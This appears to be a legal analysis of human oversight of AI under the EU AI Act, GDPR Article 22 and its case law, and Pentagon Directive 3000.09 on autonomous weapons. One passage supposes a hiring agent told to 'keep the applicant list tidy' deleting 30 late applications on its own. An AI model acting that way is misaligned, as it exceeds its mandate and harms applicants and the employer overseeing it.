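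Bauer, who runs a compliance firm in Tallinn, calls the requirement a "capability standard" and doubts that a regulator can verify it. He thinks outsiders can see that an employer has assigned and trained somebody, but that this is a poor guide to whether that person could take over. He also cites the Commission's draft guidelines on classification, but those give no weight to human involvement, so they don't settle how good the oversight in Article 14 has to be.

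Existing methods for checking compliance mostly examine whether oversight is possible. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) proposes seven checks for human oversight. An assessor would confirm, for example, that an operator can take control at any time and that tamper-evident logs record the system's actions. The paper distinguishes controls, which examine procedures and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves, and all seven checks are controls. Three concern users' consent, preferences and ability to opt out, none of which Article 14 mentions. An assessor could complete all seven without finding out whether the twenty recruiters catch any errors.

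AESIA's forced-error mode shows that a more demanding check is feasible and weakens Bauer's claim that nobody can verify the capability. The most convincing interpretation lies between the two extremes and requires a provider to be able to show that trained people, working at a realistic pace, can catch serious errors often enough to reduce the risk. The provider doesn't have to guarantee that every overseer will be alert, since the deployer chooses and manages those people. The design in the example fails this test, because the recruiters had the training and tools that the provider intended and still missed 45 of the 50 errors.

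There is no official answer yet on what "effectively" means. The draft guidelines cover only classification, and guidance on meeting the requirements is still to follow, as Bollard, King and colleagues noted in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (2026). In the meantime, providers of most systems in Annex III, including hiring agents, will be the first to decide what the word means for their products, because they assess their own compliance without an outside body.

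### The draft standard on human oversight

The EU usually leaves the technical detail of product-safety law to standards bodies. Companies don't have to follow these standards. But once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, a provider that follows it is presumed to meet the legal requirements the standard covers, unless the authorities show that it doesn't.

The draft standard prEN 18229-1 originally covered logging, transparency and human oversight. It now covers only logging, according to iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework*. In March 2026, Serbia's standards institute registered a separate third part on transparency and human oversight (ISS, *AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). By August, that part, prEN 18229-3, covered human oversight alone. Older commentary that refers to prEN 18229-1 as the oversight standard is therefore out of date.

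The table of contents in *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), from the German standards institute DIN, shows that the draft is more specific than Article 14 on several points. The draft divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention triggered by an alert, and retrospective review. It has separate clauses on how quickly somebody must react, on overloaded overseers and on testing for automation bias. It also sets separate functional requirements for disregarding, overriding and reversing an output, and for moving to a safe state. It limits how much risk a provider may leave to the deployer's measures. For biometric identification, it covers blocking unreviewed outputs and keeping reviewers independent of each other.

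None of the headings mentions agents, but two bear directly on them. One clause deals with cases in which real-time human intervention is technically infeasible, as it may be when an agent makes hundreds of tool calls a minute. Retrospective review is one of the three categories, so the drafters apparently accept that checking after the event can sometimes count as oversight. *AI Agents Under EU Law* argues that later review is not enough for irreversible actions, such as sending an external email or making a payment, if the remaining risk is unacceptable. It recommends a confirmation step before such actions, while the parts of the run that don't depend on them continue.

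The clause on testing for automation bias also matters to the dispute about "effectively". If the final standard requires providers to test how people behave with the system, a working override button will not be enough to earn the presumption of conformity. A provider could still ignore the standard and defend a weaker interpretation of the law, but without the presumption.

*BS EN 18229-3 AI trustworthiness framework*, from the British standards body BSI, states that the draft is written mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service. The draft is therefore unlikely to help an employer much in choosing its overseers under Article 26.

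The draft standard may still change. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The European standards bodies had aimed to finish the AI Act standards by the end of 2026, and to save time they allowed six of the most delayed drafts to go straight to publication after a positive vote at the enquiry stage. The first standard cited under the Act covers quality management. The Commission announced it on 19 October, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that it creates a presumption of conformity with Article 17, on quality management systems. It creates no such presumption for human oversight.

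In November 2026, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness in how these standards are developed. That openness matters for Article 14 because a technical committee may decide much of what "effectively" means in practice.

Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that the high-risk duties start on fixed dates, whether or not the committee has finished the standards. A delay in the standards would matter most for remote biometric identification. Under Article 43, providers of these systems may assess their own systems only if they have applied harmonised standards or the Commission's substitute specifications. Otherwise, an independent body must assess the system, including the measures that enforce the two-person rule.

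## How much human involvement the GDPR requires in a decision

Article 22 of the GDPR applies to individual decisions, so it can cover some of an agent's decisions and not others, even when the software stays the same. For example, Article 22 may not apply when a recruiter works through a hiring agent's recommendations, but it does apply if she is ill and the agent sends out the rejections by itself.

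### The restriction, the exceptions and the safeguards

Article 22(1) restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. Article 22(2) allows them if they are necessary for entering into or performing a contract with that person, if EU or national law authorises them, or if the person has explicitly consented. A law that authorises such decisions must also contain suitable safeguards. Recital 71 gives the monitoring of fraud and tax evasion as an example of a purpose for which a law may authorise them.

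Most companies would like to rely on the contract exception, and its scope depends on the word "necessary". WP251, the EU data-protection authorities' joint guidelines on automated decisions, interprets the word narrowly. The controller has to consider whether a less intrusive method would achieve the same purpose. The guidelines accept that an employer with tens of thousands of applications for one post may have no practical way to shortlist candidates without automatic sifting. An employer with 200 applications would struggle to make that argument, since a recruiter could read them in a few days.

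Consent is a weak basis for letting an AI agent make hiring decisions. It has to be freely given, and an applicant who thinks she would lose the job by refusing isn't choosing freely. An employer could solve this by offering a human assessment on equal terms to anyone who declines the automated one, but then it needs enough recruiters to assess everybody who asks.

Under Article 22(3), a controller that relies on contract or consent must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. These safeguards work best together. If a hiring agent rejects a nurse because it misread a two-year gap in her CV, she needs a chance to explain that she was working abroad, a human who reads her explanation, and a procedure that can change the outcome. If a law authorises the decision instead, that law must provide the safeguards.

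Paragraph 4 is stricter about sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade-union membership. Even when a decision is necessary for a contract or falls under another of the three exceptions, the controller may base it on such data only if the person has explicitly consented to that use or a law permits it for reasons of substantial public interest. Both cases also require suitable safeguards.

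This rule is harder to follow with an agent than with an ordinary scoring program, which uses only the fields its designers selected. An agent reads whole documents, so it may find a cancer diagnosis in a covering letter, or a union post on an applicant's website if it can search the web. Nobody may know whether this affected the result. An employer could remove such details before the agent sees the file, or block its web access. Telling the agent to ignore them is a weaker measure, because the employer would have to show that the instruction worked.

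### A prohibition or a right

The wording and placement of Article 22 support the view that people have to invoke it themselves. Paragraph 1 grants a "right", and the article appears in the GDPR's chapter on individual rights, next to the right to object.

WP251 treated Article 22(1) as a general prohibition, which applies whether or not anyone objects. The exceptions support this reading. If the restriction started only when a person objected, the exception for people who had consented would rarely matter, since few of them would object. A restriction that depended on objections also wouldn't protect people who never learn that a machine decided their case.

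In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice also described the provision as a prohibition in principle, which a controller can infringe even if nobody invokes it. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR*, a study of the judgment and of decisions by national courts and data-protection authorities, describes the dispute as resolved. An employer whose agent rejects 3,000 applicants overnight when no exception applies therefore breaks the law 3,000 times, even if nobody complains.

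### One human before the decision, another after it

Under Article 22, the legal effect of human involvement depends on whether it comes before or after the decision. If a person takes a meaningful part before the decision, it isn't solely automated, so the article doesn't apply and the company needs no exception. Human review after a complaint is one of the safeguards in paragraph 3, but the decision still counts as solely automated and is lawful only if an exception covers it.

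Suppose two employers each use an agent to screen 3,000 applications. At one, recruiters consider every recommendation before the employer rejects anyone. At the other, the agent sends the rejections, and 40 people ask for a human review. The second employer has some human review, but no human looks at the other 2,960 applications. Offering review on request doesn't replace the GDPR exception that this employer needs.

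The reviewer's one advantage over the recruiter who takes part earlier is that she hears from the applicant. Under WP251, she should have the authority and ability to change the decision, and should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. But she comes in later. The GDPR gives a controller a month to respond to such a request, and two more if it is complex, and the employer may have filled the post by then.

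The AI Act generally lets a human on the loop watch a system and intervene when something looks wrong, but under the GDPR this kind of oversight may leave most decisions solely automated. If a recruiter watches 400 rejections and stops three, she has probably taken part in only those three decisions. The other 397 would still be solely automated, because she didn't use her power to stop them and so had no influence on them. The same reasoning applies to spot checks. Reading every twentieth file is a good way to find faults in an agent, but it involves a human in only one decision in twenty.

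Advance authorisation has a similar weakness. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a guide from Spain's data-protection authority (AEPD), repeats an example from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) in which a factory automatically monitors workers' productivity and uses the data to calculate their pay for each shift. Managers presumably chose the formula, but the decision on each worker's pay is still solely automated. By analogy, a manager who approves an agent's selection criteria hasn't taken part in the rejections that follow, because Article 22 concerns the decision about each applicant and she only decided how the agent should work in general.

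### What makes involvement meaningful

Article 22 doesn't specify how much a human must do, but WP251 sets out a test, which the AEPD quotes at length. A controller can't avoid Article 22 "by fabricating human involvement". If an employee routinely applies automatically generated profiles without any actual influence on the result, the decision is still solely automated. Oversight has to be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and the person carrying it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. In WP251's example of a decision that passes, a human reviews a system's recommendation and takes other factors into account before making the final decision.

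Under the same guidelines, the controller should use its data protection impact assessment, the written analysis that the GDPR requires before risky processing, to record how much humans are involved in the decision and at what stage. An authority can then check that record against practice. If an employer writes that recruiters review every rejection, but its software shows that they spend four seconds on each, the authority has reason to question the employer's account.

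The AEPD, which is separate from the AI supervisor AESIA, recommends looking at a person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. These overlap, but a person can lack any one of them and still have the others.

Authority means that the person's role allows her to change the outcome. In the AEPD's example, a judge decides on a prisoner's parole application, and the file includes an algorithm's prediction of the risk that the prisoner will reoffend. A prison officer also handles the case but cannot change the prediction or the decision, so his role does not add to the human involvement. Many office procedures include someone in the same position, such as an assistant who forwards an agent's rejections to applicants.

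To be competent, the person must understand both the subject and the system. A doctor can dispute an automated diagnosis only if she has the relevant specialty and knows what the system can and can't do. General training may not be enough when the system is used in unusual conditions.

A reviewer's independence and diligence depend largely on the employer. An organisation that has spent heavily on a system may discourage staff from questioning it, limit how many results they can dispute, or put pressure on those who do. The AEPD also warns about reviewers who treat the machine as an authority and rarely question it. It recommends continuous review of the process and, in some cases, more than one reviewer.

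Capacity means having a procedure that lets the person step in before the decision takes effect, along with the necessary information, suitable tools and enough time. The AEPD points out that some effects arrive too quickly for anybody to intervene, as when a system refuses to let a passenger board a flight. It also calculates that an employee who must check 100 reports a day, each 100 pages long, has to read and analyse about 21 pages a minute. Her involvement would not be meaningful even if she had full authority and excellent training.

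Neither WP251 nor the AEPD sets a minimum rate of disagreement, and they are right not to. A careful recruiter may agree with an accurate agent 98 times in 100, and a careless one may overrule it at random to appear involved. An agreement rate close to 100% is a good reason to investigate, but an authority would still have to find out how the recruiter reached her decisions. The test also concerns people's working conditions more than their results. Experiments are needed to find out whether people catch a machine's errors even in good conditions.

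### SCHUFA: when a score is the decision

The most important judgment on the article, SCHUFA (C-634/21), closed an easy way to avoid it. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay a debt and sells this score to banks and other companies. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked the agency which data it held and how it had reached its result. SCHUFA gave her the score and a general outline of its method, but withheld the weight of each factor as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

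The data-protection authority in Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, so she went to court. The German court asked the Court of Justice whether calculating the score could itself be an automated decision. The Court of Justice held that it can, if the company that receives the score "draws strongly" on it to establish, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court, a low score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

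The judges were worried about a gap in protection. If the score was only preparation for a decision, Article 22 wouldn't apply to SCHUFA, and the woman couldn't demand that SCHUFA explain the automated decision. The bank generally couldn't explain a calculation it hadn't made. By treating the score as the decision, the Court placed the duty to explain on SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked.

The judgment doesn't make every score a decision. A bank that gives a score modest weight, alongside an interview and its own figures, isn't drawing strongly on it. The Court didn't say how much reliance counts as strong, and descriptions of the holding vary. The AEPD, for example, refers to a third party that bases its decision on the score "in a decisive way". The test is how the bank behaves in practice, so having an employee formally sign each refusal doesn't settle the matter. The judgment is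 also an obvious starting point for asking which of an agent's many steps is the decision.

### Uber and Ola: token review

The Amsterdam cases concern decisions that involved humans, at least formally. Uber had closed several drivers' accounts because its systems had detected signs of fraud. When the drivers asked for information about the automated decision, Uber replied that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour. Uber said that employees in a specialist risk team then investigated, and that two of them had to agree before it closed an account.

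In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted this account and found that the decisions weren't solely automated. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal disagreed in April 2023 because Uber hadn't shown that its employees' involvement was much more than symbolic. Uber hadn't made clear, for example, what qualifications and knowledge the employees had. The drivers were therefore entitled to an explanation of how Uber had reached its decisions about them.

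The outcome depended on Uber's failure to prove that its staff made a difference, even though it ran the process and knew what they did. The Court of Appeal didn't find that nobody at Uber had looked at the files. A company that relies on human involvement should therefore keep records of what its reviewers saw, how long they took and which recommendations they rejected. The case is also a warning about copying the AI Act's two-person rule for biometric matches, because two people who approve whatever the software flags exercise no judgment.

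Drivers brought a parallel case against Ola, another ride-hailing company. The District Court found that Ola's software made deductions from drivers' earnings with no human involvement, which made this an easier case than Uber's. On appeal, the drivers also won information about their fraud-probability scores and earnings profiles.

In these cases, the effects of small decisions can add up. A driver who misses one fare has hardly suffered a significant effect, but software that ranks him lower for months can take away much of his income. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* suggests that the article would not cover a failure to be selected for one transaction, but would cover flagging, downranking or penalising a person if this changes his standing in the system and his access to later opportunities. The study also argues that a series of automated steps can trigger the article through their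 combined effect. This is a scholar's proposal, not settled law, but it fits the way platforms work better than looking at each fare alone.

### Explaining the decision

The GDPR entitles people subject to automated decisions under Article 22 to "meaningful information about the logic involved", because they can't contest a decision they don't understand. The Court of Justice explained what this phrase means in Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025.

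A mobile-phone company refused a customer a ten-euro-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet, a credit agency, found her creditworthiness inadequate. She asked how the agency had reached this result but got too little information to check it. The Court held that she was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, but it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

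In Dun & Bradstreet, the Court also held that trade secrets don't automatically justify withholding an explanation. A company that claims an explanation would reveal protected information must give that information to the authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see.

*Lessons from Hamburg Commissioner for Data Protection and Freedom of Information’s €492,000* (2025), a commentary by the law firm Clyde & Co, reports that Hamburg's data-protection commissioner fined a financial company 492,000 euros. The company's algorithms had rejected credit-card applications from people with good credit, without human oversight. The commissioner imposed the fine because the company didn't adequately explain the rejections when applicants asked, not because no human was involved. The fine would have been higher if the company hadn't cooperated.

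Agents' decisions are particularly hard to explain. A credit agency can work out what would have happened if a customer had earned 200 euros more by running the same formula again. An agent built on a language model may take different steps the second time, and the reasons it gives for its first result may not be the real causes. A log of its tool calls would show which documents it opened, but not how much weight it gave them. A company that can't explain its agent's decisions would do better to limit the agent to gathering documents and let a fixed formula or a human decide.

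Article 86 of the AI Act will add a right to explanation for people affected by decisions based on the output of many high-risk systems. Clyde & Co points out that it can cover cases outside Article 22 of the GDPR, including those in which a human took part. The deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Because the right depends on the high-risk lists, it may have little practical effect before the high-risk rules start in December 2027.

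### Applying the test to agents

In a January 2026 report on agentic AI, the ICO said that organisations remain responsible for the data-protection compliance of the agents they develop and deploy. An employer therefore can't blame the agent for a decision that nobody planned. The ICO also listed more automated decision-making among the likely risks, as agents rapidly take over more complex tasks. If an agent with a general instruction to "keep the applicant list tidy" deletes 30 late applications, it may have made 30 decisions under Article 22.

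The AEPD's factors apply well to agents, although they weren't designed for them, and the information factor is likely to be the hardest to satisfy. To assess one applicant, an agent might open a CV, two references, a work sample and a professional profile, then write a paragraph for the recruiter. If she reads only that paragraph, she sees what the agent selected rather than all the relevant data, and the agent may have left out a reference containing a fact that would have changed her mind. The AEPD expects a reviewer to know about relevant data that the system didn't take into account, and a summary by the same system can't reliably provide that. The recruiter therefore needs the original documents and enough time to read them.

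The time people have for review then limits how many decisions an agent can handle. A recruiter who reviews 200 applications in an eight-hour day has under two and a half minutes for each. This might be enough to confirm that an applicant lacks a compulsory licence, but it is too little to assess a work sample. If the number of applications doubles, the employer can hire more recruiters, give the agent fewer decisions or rely on an exception, but it can't claim that the same recruiter still takes part in every decision.

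If an agent presents 300 proposed rejections and a recruiter approves them all with one click, without looking at the individual cases, her approval is hard to distinguish from the routine application of profiles that WP251 describes. The click does put a human in the loop, since nothing happens until she approves, and it may satisfy the company's own rules. A more defensible design would let the agent invite strong applicants to an interview by itself but hold each rejection for a recruiter. However, if there are only ten interview slots, the agent still decides who is left out by choosing whom to invite.

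### The proposal to reword Article 22

The European Commission proposed a new version of Article 22 in November 2025, in the data-protection part of its Digital Omnibus. That part is a separate bill from the AI amendments that became law in 2026. The new version would replace the opening right with a statement that a controller may take solely automated decisions only in the three cases already allowed. It would also change the contract exception, so that a decision could be "necessary" even if a human could have made it.

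Critics focused on the change of form. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, said the proposal moves away from a general ban and would make automated decisions easier. EDRi (2026), a network of digital-rights groups, also objected to the departure from a prohibition with limited exceptions. This criticism is a little overstated, since allowing automated decisions "only" in three cases still rules out all others. The change to the contract exception matters more. The employer with 200 applications could no longer lose simply because a recruiter had time to read them, and the human who steps in after a complaint would become the main protection for many applicants.

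Member state governments in the Council of the EU resisted the new form. The Council's first draft, in February 2026, would have kept fully automated decisions prohibited, according to *Datenschutz-Reform*, a report by the German news site Netzpolitik. In April, the Council's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note from the presidency, confirmed that the compromise preserved "the structure of the prohibition with limited exemptions". But the compromise kept the looser view of necessity in a recital, so that an automated decision could be necessary for a contract even if automation was not the only way to make it. A recital can't override an article, but courts use recitals to interpret articles, so this wording would still undermine the narrow reading in WP251.

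It isn't clear how much of this survived. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital)* (2026), a presidency note from June, lists many simplifications to the GDPR, none of which concerns Article 22. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026). The summary of that position in the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* doesn't mention the article either. The Council may have kept the compromise from April or dropped the amendment, but the prohibition would stay either way.

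Negotiations can start only once the European Parliament has its own position. According to the Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*, its committees on industry and civil liberties share responsibility for the bill. Until the two institutions agree on a text, the present Article 22 and the case law on it apply.

The United Kingdom has gone further than the Commission proposed. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced the general restriction with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. A British company may now make most significant decisions by solely automated means without having to show contractual necessity, legal authorisation or consent. It must tell people about such decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Strict conditions remain for decisions based on sensitive data. The Act also defines a solely automated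 decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", which gives the test in the European guidelines a counterpart in British statute. If a recruiter's involvement isn't meaningful, a British employer generally has to offer a review afterwards, whereas an employer in the EU may have had no right to let its agent decide at all.

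## What the Pentagon means by appropriate levels of human judgment

Under Article 22 of the GDPR, a decision about a person counts as solely automated unless a human took a meaningful part in that particular decision. Directive 3000.09 is looser. Commanders and operators must be able to exercise judgment over the use of force, but they can do so hours before a weapon finds its target.

### The version in force

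The January 2023 text still appears to be current. President Trump ordered an update in his June memorandum, NSPM-11, but it had not been made public by early December 2026. The Defense Department may have issued the update without publishing it, as it did with its new targeting doctrine in April, although it published both the 2012 and 2023 versions of the directive.

The White House memorandum gives little indication of how an update would affect the standard. It doesn't use the phrase "human judgment". It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which means that somebody can monitor their operation and results and take corrective action. Under the memorandum, the department could keep the present standard or replace it with a duty to monitor and correct.

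Under the memorandum, no supplier may be able to disable a system that the forces depend on, or change it significantly without the government's approval. A company that makes the AI in a weapon therefore can't keep a veto over its use. This had been in dispute since February, when Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, describes the department's response as "unprecedented coercive actions".

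The department is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to use many more of these weapons. The command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027 (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its support in Congress is uncertain, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous*. The directive would bind the command, since it covers every part of the department. But it assigns the duties to design weapons for human judgment and certify operators' training to the military departments, Special Operations Command and the heads of defence agencies. If the new command is to develop its own drones, an update to the directive should add it to that list.

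### What the standard requires

The directive's glossary defines neither "appropriate" nor "human judgment", so readers have to infer their meaning from the surrounding text. The judgment concerns "the use of force", which is broader than a single target or shot. A captain exercises it when deciding to switch on a ship's automatic defences for one night, as does an operator when firing at one missile. The standard refers to commanders as well as operators, so they can divide the judgment between them.

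The directive's central sentence covers the design of weapons, which must "allow" people to exercise judgment. A separate paragraph requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement (the orders on when forces may fire). Unlike the AI Act, the directive therefore puts a duty on the individual as well as on the organisation.

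The standard doesn't require a human in the loop, and it doesn't always require one on the loop, because the department permits autonomous weapons that nobody supervises after activation.

The US government explained "appropriate" in a paper it submitted in August 2018 to the UN expert group on lethal autonomous weapons. The paper calls the term flexible because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level can vary with the weapon, the type of warfare and the circumstances, and even between functions of the same weapon.

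The 2018 paper also distinguishes judgment from control. An operator may control every aspect of a weapon, but she exercises little or no judgment if she presses a button by reflex to approve the strikes it recommends. An automatic gun such as Phalanx, which protects ships, can hit incoming missiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner, so giving a human control of the aiming would make it harder for the captain to achieve what he wants.

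European data-protection authorities are equally critical of reflexive approval, but they conclude that a decision approved this way is still solely automated. The US government concludes that a human may exercise better judgment at another point, such as when deciding whether to activate the weapon.

### A ship defends itself

Suppose a destroyer's missile-defence system consists of a radar, a computer and short-range interceptors. An anti-ship missile flying at 300 metres a second covers the last six kilometres in 20 seconds, so the crew can set the system to fire by itself.

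The directive classifies the system by who selects the target. If the operator marks one incoming missile on her screen and the system shoots it down, she has selected the target, so the system is semi-autonomous. The same is true if she marks a salvo of six and the computer sets the order and timing of the shots, because a particular salvo is a "specific target group". A general class of targets does not count as a specific target group, so if the crew sets the system to shoot anything that flies like an anti-ship missile, the computer selects each target and the system is autonomous. A weapon with both modes needs the same senior approval as any other autonomous weapon, unless an exemption applies.

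The 2012 definition, as quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 version drops "human" but defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. An AI agent that chose targets for the ship would therefore not be an operator. If the interceptors struck targets that the agent had chosen and no human had selected, the system would be autonomous, even if other agents had checked the list.

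The destroyer's system also counts as operator-supervised if the crew can end an engagement before unacceptable damage occurs, including when the weapon malfunctions. A stop switch alone may not be enough. If the interceptors launch two seconds after the alarm, the crew needs either a way to destroy them in flight or good reason to think a stray one would do little harm.

**Limits of time and area.** Before the ship passes through a strait at night, the captain spends an hour studying the routes of airliners and the positions of fishing boats. He then authorises automatic mode from 2 to 5 a.m., within six kilometres of the ship, against objects that approach low and fast. This advance authorisation contains most of the human judgment about force that anyone will exercise that night. The directive requires enough testing and preparation to give "sufficient confidence" that the system will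 keep its engagements within such limits.

If the system can't complete an engagement within the limits, it must end it or get more input from the operator before continuing. For example, an incoming missile might swerve so that an interceptor would have to follow it towards the fishing boats. The operator may not have time to answer, and if the system breaks off, the missile may turn back towards the ship. Engineers have to decide during development which response the system will use in each situation, so they make part of the judgment even though they won't be aboard the destroyer.

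The directive does not set a maximum time or area. A limit works only if the system can detect when it has reached that limit. A captain's intention to spare every civilian aircraft has no effect on a system that can't distinguish a light aircraft from a missile.

**Interface and training.** The display must be readily understandable to a trained operator. It must show the system's status, distinguish her actions from the system's, and come with clear procedures for switching functions on and off. On the destroyer, confusion over the mode would be especially dangerous, because an operator who thinks the system needs her approval to act, when it is already in automatic mode, can't exercise judgment over its actions.

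The Navy must certify that it has trained operators to exercise appropriate judgment with the system. It must also review the training periodically, so that commanders and operators understand the system's limitations under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to exploit them. The captain needs this knowledge as much as the operator does, because he may otherwise authorise automatic mode in heavy rain, which makes the radar produce false tracks.

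**Testing.** Before the ship sails, testers judge whether the system is reliable enough to carry out decisions people made in advance. They must test it in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts, which for the destroyer could mean jamming, decoys or a swarm of cheap drones. They must also look for emergent behaviour that nobody anticipated. If the system contains AI, they must verify that it is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram its algorithms with new data.

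Testing continues after the first operational trials. When engineers change the software, testers must check that critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation sets standards for these tests and can require separate tests of each new operating state, or condition the system can be in. According to Liang, the department's latest budget request would cut funding for the director's office by two-thirds.

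There is little public evidence of how well programmes follow these rules. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Four said their projects' requirements did not align with the department's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The survey casts doubt on the monitoring, which the directive requires for weapons, but it doesn't prove that anyone breached the directive, since some projects were at an early stage and the sample included tools as well as weapons. The office that helps teach the principles had filled only three of its 10 posts.

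### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

An autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, which means making it available for operational use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment in the second. Formal development starts only after early design work, so engineers may have spent years on a weapon before the first review. A prototype that the forces put into operational use counts as fielded.

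The destroyer's system needs neither review, because the directive exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, other crewed platforms or bases against sudden or mass attacks, provided they target only "materiel" (roughly, equipment). A similar exemption covers the supervised defence of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. The directive also exempts semi-autonomous weapons and weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for instance by jamming a drone's radio.

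These exemptions remove only the senior review. The Navy still has to design the system for human judgment, test it, train the crew and carry out a legal review. Department guidance must require a written record of why an exemption applies, before development and again before fielding. A working group of department officials can advise, but only if the Navy asks. The Navy assesses for itself whether an exemption applies, much as providers do under the AI Act's exception for minor systems.

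Suppose the Navy wants the same computer to find and strike the trucks that launch the missiles, 80 kilometres inland. This is no longer local defence, so the new version needs both reviews. Before development, the officials must verify that the design allows appropriate human judgment and keeps engagements within the intended limits. The system's design and planned use must also account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. The officials also need to see a preliminary legal review and plans for testing.

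Before fielding the weapon, the Navy must go beyond plans and demonstrate that the system, its interface and the training allow commanders and operators to exercise appropriate judgment. It must also show that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. The three officials judge the weapon and its planned uses in general. They can't know which road the trucks will take or who will be driving beside them, so the commander who launches a particular attack still has to judge those circumstances.

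An approval covers the weapon as the officials reviewed it. If the algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures later differ substantially, the weapon needs a new review. The directive doesn't define "substantially", which matters for AI that engineers retrain every few months. Commanders in the field need approval to use an exempt system outside its exemption, so the captain can't turn his ship's defences on the trucks just because they are within range.

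Any of the reviewing officials may ask the deputy secretary to waive the review for urgent military need. The waiver doesn't remove the standard or the duties to test the weapon and train its crew, which are set out elsewhere in the directive, but the senior officials would no longer have to verify that the Navy had met them. Congress included a provision on these waivers in the defence act for fiscal 2026, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

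### When software proposes the targets

The destroyer's operator watches a machine defend her own ship, but the Pentagon is now preparing to give AI a larger role in attack. In April 2026 it revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures for choosing what the forces fire at, without publishing the new text. Bloomberg reviewed the document, and NDTV published its report as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine describes current systems as having a human in the loop who initiates actions, and future ones as systems "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future war may require completely autonomous systems.

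These passages come from a chapter on the future of targeting, so they set a direction but don't approve any weapon. The doctrine also calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" on decisions made with AI but doesn't supply them.

A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI doesn't autonomously select or strike targets. The directive is less strict, since it allows a human to be on the loop instead and allows some weapons to operate with no human supervision once they have passed the senior review. The official was describing present practice, which the department can change without amending the directive.

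On the day of Bloomberg's report, the Pentagon also announced new AI tools for targeting and battle management. Its chief digital and AI officer described them as a network of AI agents that would keep human judgment "at the center of every targeting decision". The directive obliges the department to keep that promise only if the agents are part of a weapon system, and it is unclear whether software at a headquarters is.

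CSIS proposes to settle the question by treating targeting software as a weapon system. Suppose an agent combines drone video, radio intercepts and satellite images into a list of 40 targets, and an officer sends pilots the ones she accepts. Under this proposal, the agent would probably be a semi-autonomous weapon system.

The agent would then still not need senior review, but the department would have to test it against an enemy who plants false signals, give the officer a display she can understand, train her and review the system's legality. These duties would be valuable because the officer can judge only what the agent shows her. If she forwarded all 40 targets unread, it would be hard to argue that an operator had selected them. The agent and the weapons together would then look like an autonomous system, which needs senior review.

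The proposal needs to limit what it covers, since weather forecasts and maps also influence what the forces attack. A definition limited to software that nominates particular targets would exclude most of these. In *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) also favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them.

Senator Adam Schiff has proposed a wider definition in the U.S. Senate's *HALO Act* (2026). It would define an autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, or engage" targets without further human intervention, whereas the directive's wording is "select and engage". With "or", a weapon that finds targets by itself would be autonomous even if a human fired every shot, so the destroyer's system would be autonomous in both of its modes.

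### Whether "appropriate" constrains anyone

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that a growing number of states and campaign groups want autonomous weapons to be regulated internationally or banned. Critics of the US standard argue that the word "appropriate" is too vague to restrain anybody. Human Rights Watch objected to the ambiguity in 2023, and Liang observes that the term still has no clear definition.

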